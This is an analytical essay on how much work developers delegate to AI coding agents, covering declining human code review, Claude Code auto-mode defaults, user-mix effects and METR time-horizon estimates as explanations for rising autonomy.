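A company's own records avoid some of these problems, because they cover everyone who writes and reviews its code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, and none of its employees is an author.

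Output per active developer did double, from about 21 pull requests a month to 44. The total number grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the firm's figures imply roughly the following:

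| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore commenting on more pull requests than before, and the number they approved without comment nearly tripled. Unreviewed work still grew ninefold, because the extra reviewing fell far short of the extra code. This fits Anthropic's account that human attention has become the bottleneck among its own staff, and these data come from a company that buys coding agents instead of making them.

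The decline in oversight doesn't seem to reflect special trust in the agents' code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, people were about as likely to review the ones the firm had labelled AI-written as the others. The AI-labelled ones also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to a decision, so reviewers evidently took them seriously. There was too much code to review, and by the end of the period the firm was sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Part of the decline was therefore company policy, and individual developers may have had little say in it.

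Coarse measures of quality held steady. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that these measures would miss many defects. Reviewers easily miss hidden defects, as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, and teams can't undo mistakes they haven't noticed.

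The firm's activity records also complicate the Ramp result. Alongside AI use, work outside each developer's usual hours rose from 7% to 11% of recorded activity, and active weekend days rose from 0.3 to about 0.6 a month per developer. The amounts were small, and the increase seems to reflect people working longer, not agents running alone. An analyst who saw only the dates might have mistaken it for a sign of autonomy.

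The firm paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had set a public target, so He and colleagues regard its gains in output as closer to an upper limit than an average. Firms with less new code would presumably put less strain on their reviewers, but Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work, also found signs of strain in telemetry from 22,000 developers. Pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption, and the median time in review more than quintupled.

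## Is rising model capability the cause?

Better models are probably one reason people delegate more work to AI agents, but no published study appears to separate their effect from other changes over the same period. Users gained experience, companies redesigned their products, and the mix of users and tasks shifted. Any of these can change the usage figures even if the models stay the same.

A developer who approved every step of the login repair in October 2025 might let the agent run unattended a year later for several reasons. Newer models may get the fix right more often. She may have learned, over hundreds of sessions, which jobs she needs to watch. The agent's maker may have changed the default so that the agent no longer asks for her approval. An average across users can also rise even if nobody's habits change, because the mix of users or tasks has changed.

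Model capability, user trust and product defaults overlap as explanations. A user can learn to trust a model only if it is usually right, and a company is unlikely to turn off default approval requests if its agent often deletes files.

### Smooth growth and sudden releases

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length. Anthropic argues that model capability can't be the whole explanation. If it were, turn length should jump at each model launch, but it rose steadily. Anthropic suggests that heavy users' growing trust in the tool, people trying more ambitious tasks, and improvements to Claude Code itself all contributed.

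The argument rules out only the possibility that better models are the sole cause of the rise and take effect at once. Anthropic likewise claims only that the rise "isn't purely a result of increased capabilities". The rise could look smooth even if better models had a large effect, because people don't all change models on the same day.

A new model can cause a steady rise in the length of the longest turns if people switch to it gradually. Suppose one turn in a thousand lasts longer than 25 minutes with an old model and longer than 45 minutes with a new one, and that among these very long turns, each doubling of length halves the number of turns that last that long. If a tenth of all turns moves to the new model each week, the overall 99.9th percentile rises by two minutes a week for ten weeks, and the new model causes the entire rise.

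Uptake may be faster than that in practice, since many people use whichever model the product offers them. But it isn't complete, as only 54% of Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's spring 2026 data used Opus, the company's strongest class of models.

Even people who switch on launch day may not hand over larger jobs immediately. A developer might give a new model several small bugs before she lets it rewrite the login system, so her longest turn would come weeks after the release. In that case, the better model would have led to longer turns by increasing her trust, and the growing trust that Anthropic describes wouldn't be an alternative to capability as an explanation.

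Turn length can also hide an improvement in the models. Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version of the same model, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes. If a release made the agent both faster and better, users could hand over much larger jobs while turns stayed the same length.

It is also unclear how much turn length should increase with each release. METR's time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time, makes progress look like regular multiples. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time, and then get harder at a fairly steady rate. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore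 much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A launch that looks like a leap on METR's chart may be a modest gain in ability, so it is not a reason to expect an equally large increase in turn length.

The chart's seven-day rolling average turns a one-day jump into a week-long slope, but a single large jump would still stand out within a three-month rise.

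The longest turns got shorter after mid-January, which is better evidence that something other than capability matters, because the available models hadn't got worse. The decline was only a few minutes, though, and the number of users was doubling at the time. The series therefore shows that capability isn't the only influence, but it doesn't measure how much capability matters.

### The same model in two products

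Anthropic's June 2026 comparison of its products comes closer to separating the effect of the model from that of the product. On the 1-to-5 scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork. Model choice could have explained this gap, because 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, compared with 10% of the others. When Anthropic compared only sessions on Sonnet, its mid-range model, the gap was still 0.26 points. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

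That is a reasonable account of the gap between the products, since about 70% of it remained when the model class was the same. But this doesn't mean that changing the product affects a given session more than changing the model does. The products' Opus shares differ by only 44 percentage points, so even a strong effect of Opus would explain a small part of the gap. If the effects of product and model add up, and models other than Opus all behave like Sonnet, then to account for the 0.11 points of the gap that disappeared when the model class was the same, Opus must add about 0.25 points to a session, almost exactly as much as Claude Code adds.

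This rough calculation probably overstates the effect of the model, because people choose Opus for different work, and some of the 0.25 points may come from the tasks. Anthropic found in its March report that paying chat users picked Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones.

The 0.26 points may overstate the effect of the product for a similar reason. A developer can open the chat window to talk through a design and Claude Code to get the work done, so the difference between the products partly reflects whether she had already decided to delegate. Anthropic found that people delegated more in Claude Code on the same kinds of task, which partly addresses this problem, but two people who both want a blog post may want very different amounts of say in it.

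The product itself could also matter. A developer using a chatbot has to take part in every round, while Claude Code runs the tests itself. This works only if the model can interpret a failed test and choose a sensible next step, so the product also depends on model capability.

The comparison covers a single period, so it can't by itself explain a rise over time. Product design could raise average autonomy if people moved from chat to Claude Code, as many programmers did. If a tenth of all sessions moved and took on the higher autonomy typical of Claude Code, the combined average would rise by about 0.04 points. The average within chat rose by 0.03 points between November 2025 and February 2026, so even a small shift between products could matter as much.

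### When auto mode became the default

A change of default can alter the figures much faster than a movement between products. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The change affected people differently depending on their earlier choices:

- Users who had never chosen a default saw a notice in the product, and their new sessions started in auto mode.
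- Users who had chosen a different default might see a single prompt asking whether they wanted to switch.
- Users whose Team administrator had set the default saw no change.
- Customers on the Enterprise plan, and those who reached Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider, still had to turn auto mode on. Anthropic planned to switch them over in about a month.

Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens that the classifier uses. On 22 October, it said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Administrators of Enterprise accounts would get an email before their organisations switched.

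Before August, newcomers had to turn on auto-approve themselves, but since then it has been on by default. Suppose 100 newcomers each run one session, and 20 of them would have turned it on. If 90 keep the new default, the auto-approve rate rises from 20% to 90%, even though nobody trusts the agent more. The rate now mostly measures how many people accept the default.

The link between auto-approve and experience may also weaken or reverse. New users now start without approval prompts, while established users are the most likely to have set their own default, which may be Manual mode. Data from late 2026 could therefore show auto-approve use falling with experience, even if every user became more trusting over time.

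Some choices remain visible in usage data because users must decide to switch back to Manual mode or on to bypass mode. Researchers would need to count these choices separately. If people left bypass mode for auto mode because auto mode seldom interrupts them, the total share of auto-approved sessions wouldn't change, but more of those sessions would have a check on them.

Anthropic says the new default, auto mode, also lets Claude work for longer stretches and makes models built for long tasks, such as Opus 5, more practical to leave running for hours. If the longest turns grew after August, both the model and the default would be plausible causes.

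Anthropic's reasoning also suggests that capability can increase delegation even if no user decides to trust the agent more. The company judged its models and classifier good enough to run without prompts, then made that the default for everyone who hadn't expressed a preference.

### Why experience points both ways

Long-time users of the chat site are less directive than newcomers, while long-time Claude Code users run more of their sessions on full auto-approve. If experience simply made people delegate more, long-time users would delegate more than newcomers on both products.

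Anthropic's conversation classifier describes the back-and-forth over a task, while the permission log describes the stops for approval within it. A newcomer might tell the agent to fix the failing tests, approve three prompts and leave when the tests pass. An experienced developer might ask for the same fix with the prompts turned off, question the agent's approach, ask it to simplify the code and then have it add another test. The classifier would probably label the newcomer's conversation directive and the experienced developer's collaborative, but the permission log would show the newcomer approving every step and the experienced developer approving none.

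As people gain experience, they may therefore stop checking individual commands and spend more effort deciding what they want and checking whether they got it. This fits the evidence that Claude Code users make most of the planning decisions and reject far more plans than commands. The idea is still a conjecture, because nobody has published both measures for the same people.

The difference in chat may also come from the tasks people bring. Anthropic's March report lists writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party among the tasks whose users had signed up most recently. AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for a start-up were among those with the longest-standing users. Checking a sports score gives a user little reason to go back and forth, while a manuscript may need several rounds of revision. Newcomers could look directive mainly because they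 ask for simpler things.

Anthropic did control for tasks when it compared how often conversations succeeded. Longer-standing users succeeded about five percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about three points within the same narrowly defined tasks and about four with further controls, so differences in tasks explained some of it, but less than half. Controlling for tasks when comparing directive use would show whether experienced chat users work differently or just bring different tasks.

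The two studies also define experience differently. The chat study counts people as experienced if they signed up at least six months earlier, while the Claude Code chart counts sessions and covers only people who signed up in the five months before Anthropic published it. If both studies measured sign-up dates the same way, everyone in the Claude Code chart would have counted as a newer user in the chat study. The chart shows what happens when people use an agent intensively for a few months, while the chat data show who is still using the product after six months or more.

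Both comparisons also leave out people who stopped using Claude, so some of the apparent effect of experience may reflect who stayed. Some evidence suggests that the user matters apart from the model. In Claude Code, experts' prompts led to more actions even after Anthropic controlled for the model family, though expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with the product.

### How newcomers can hide a rise

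The mix of users can conceal a change that is happening to everyone. Suppose experienced users and new users each run half of all sessions, and over a few months both groups use auto-approve more often. Meanwhile, the product attracts so many newcomers that they come to run three quarters of the sessions:

| | Share of sessions, before | Auto-approved, before | Share of sessions, after | Auto-approved, after |
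|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 50% | 40% | 25% | 45% |
| New users | 50% | 20% | 75% | 25% |
| Everyone | 100% | 30% | 100% | 30% |

Hands-off use rose by five points in both groups, but the total stayed at 30% because the mix of the groups changed. Had the mix stayed the same, the total would have reached 35%. An analyst who saw only the total would miss the increase within each group.

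A change in the mix of users can also raise the total. If the rates stay at 40% for experienced users and 20% for newcomers, while newcomers fall from three quarters of sessions to half, the total rises from 25% to 30% without anyone changing how they work. A company whose growth slows could therefore report rising autonomy just because its users are more experienced on average.

Claude Code's user base doubled in early 2026, so a change in the mix of new and experienced users could have shifted its overall auto-approve rate even if neither group changed its behavior. Reporting the trend separately for each group, or recalculating the total with each group's share fixed at its starting level, would remove this effect. Anthropic has published auto-approve rates by experience for only a single point in time, so we can't tell whether newcomers in 2026 used auto-approve more than newcomers in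 2025.

The mix of tasks changed too. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent operating software, such as deploying programs or monitoring systems, grew from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. The combined share for writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. People may supervise these tasks differently from bug fixing.

A changing mix of work can't explain everything, however. Over the same months, the estimated value of the average session rose by about 43% for building new software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, so people handed over more valuable jobs even within the same kind of work. The overall average rose by only 27%, either because other kinds of work gained less or because sessions shifted towards lower-value kinds. Better models would explain the more valuable jobs within each kind of work, but so would a growing number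 of professional users.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. If the gap is large, people could delegate much more without any improvement in the models, and delegation would be limited by habits, product design and trust.

Anthropic suggests that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. It bases this partly on the smooth rise in turn length and partly on its own staff, who intervened less often while Claude succeeded more often on their hardest tasks. It also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. Anthropic writes in a footnote that it doesn't attempt to reason across these two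 measures, but in the main text it draws its conclusion from both.

The footnote is right, because a time horizon measures human working time, while a turn length measures the agent's running time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains. If an agent works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers nearly five hours of human work, so the longest turns in Claude Code would almost exactly match METR's five-hour horizon. Nobody has measured the right speed ratio to use, so the comparison can't show whether an overhang exists.

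Even with matching units, a 50% success rate is a poor guide to what people should delegate. If the developer hands over ten five-hour jobs and the agent completes half of them, she has to find and repair the five that failed. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors warns that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task. Some jobs are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when reliability is critical and the results are hard to check. He also writes that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. The agent might need help half as often, but its failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

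The horizons are also imprecise. METR's range for Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks later in January, the range narrowed but remained wide, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer. Horizons also vary by type of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. A model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only three to eight minutes on those tasks, so an overhang in coding is weak evidence of one in other uses of agents.

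METR's later results strengthen the case for rapid progress and weaken the case for a general overhang. By May 2026, its tracker put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says some abilities were still growing exponentially but models remained weaker on tasks that required judgment. METR staff didn't consider any of the evaluations designed by models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

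People may therefore have good reason to hold back on delegating work that requires judgment. Claude Code users make most of the planning decisions themselves and delegate most of the execution, which roughly matches the weaknesses and strengths METR found in the models. If an overhang exists, it is most likely in work such as the login repair, where tests quickly show whether the agent succeeded.

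Agents do worse in real workplaces than benchmarks suggest. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore probably below four hours, although months earlier METR's benchmark had put one model's at 16 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is widening.

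Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar shortfall at the research institute Epoch AI, where none of the six models she tested on the institute's own work tasks met its standard for an employee. This is a reason to doubt that users who stay involved are underusing the models' abilities. It doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, though, because an agent can be safe to leave alone for an hour and still produce work that a person has to finish.

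The best evidence for some overhang is that OpenAI's staff are far more likely than its customers to run several agents at once, though both use the same product. By mid-October 2026, according to the Russian-language article, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at a time. At OpenAI's API prices, the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day, and the most active tenth of staff used about $23,000 a day. Few employers would pay that much per employee. Customers who delegate less may lack money, suitable tasks or access to the newest models, so the difference doesn't measure how much they distrust the agent.

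### How to isolate the effect of a better model

OpenAI's figures also show why it is hard to measure the effect of capability directly. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents completed by themselves doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46%. The agents' daily work for each researcher also rose, from half of an eight-hour working day to 5.7 working days. These increases alone don't establish that better models caused the extra delegation.

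But OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored the training of models, and in 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run models. If staff split their requests equally between these two kinds of work, the success rate would be 52%. If three quarters of the requests later concerned monitoring, the rate would rise to about 66% with the same model. Giving the agents harder work would instead lower the rate, and the published figure would understate the models' improvement.

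A better design would follow the same users before and after a release, keep the permission settings and the rest of the product the same, compare similar tasks, and include a comparison group. For example, if people who moved to a new model went from 10 actions per prompt to 13, while people who stayed with the old one went from 10 to 11 over the same weeks, the model would account for about two of the three extra actions. The other would reflect experience, product updates and the season, which affected both groups.

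That estimate would still be too high if the people who switched first were the ones most eager to delegate. AI companies could avoid this bias by giving the new model to a random subset of users first. They would have to follow both groups for several weeks, since users may take that long to learn what they can safely hand over. Besides turn length, researchers would want to measure how much work the person was still doing. METR's January note lists activities to time, including writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand, and suggests using Cursor logs or screen recordings.

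No published study appears to have isolated the effect of model capability on delegation. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions comes close because its regression controls for model family and month, but it uses those controls to remove the effect of better models and isolate the effect of the user's expertise. The month controls also absorb any change that affected everyone between October and April, including a new release. The main text doesn't report how many more actions users delegated to one model than to another.

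Anthropic could also reverse its Sonnet comparison by keeping the product the same and varying the model. Comparing Opus and Sonnet sessions by the same people in Claude Code, on similar tasks, would show whether they give the stronger model more autonomy. Jellyfish Research might be able to make a similar comparison because it combines Claude Code telemetry with its customers' GitHub records, but it would need to know which model handled each turn.

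The August 2026 change of default offers a way to measure the effect of product design. Sessions on the Team plan switched to auto mode on 14 August, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on themselves. Both groups could use the same models, so if turn lengths and interruptions changed only on the Team plan, the default would be the likely cause. Users who had already chosen a setting, or whose administrator had, would have to be analysed separately. The comparison works only for the period before Enterprise accounts also switched.
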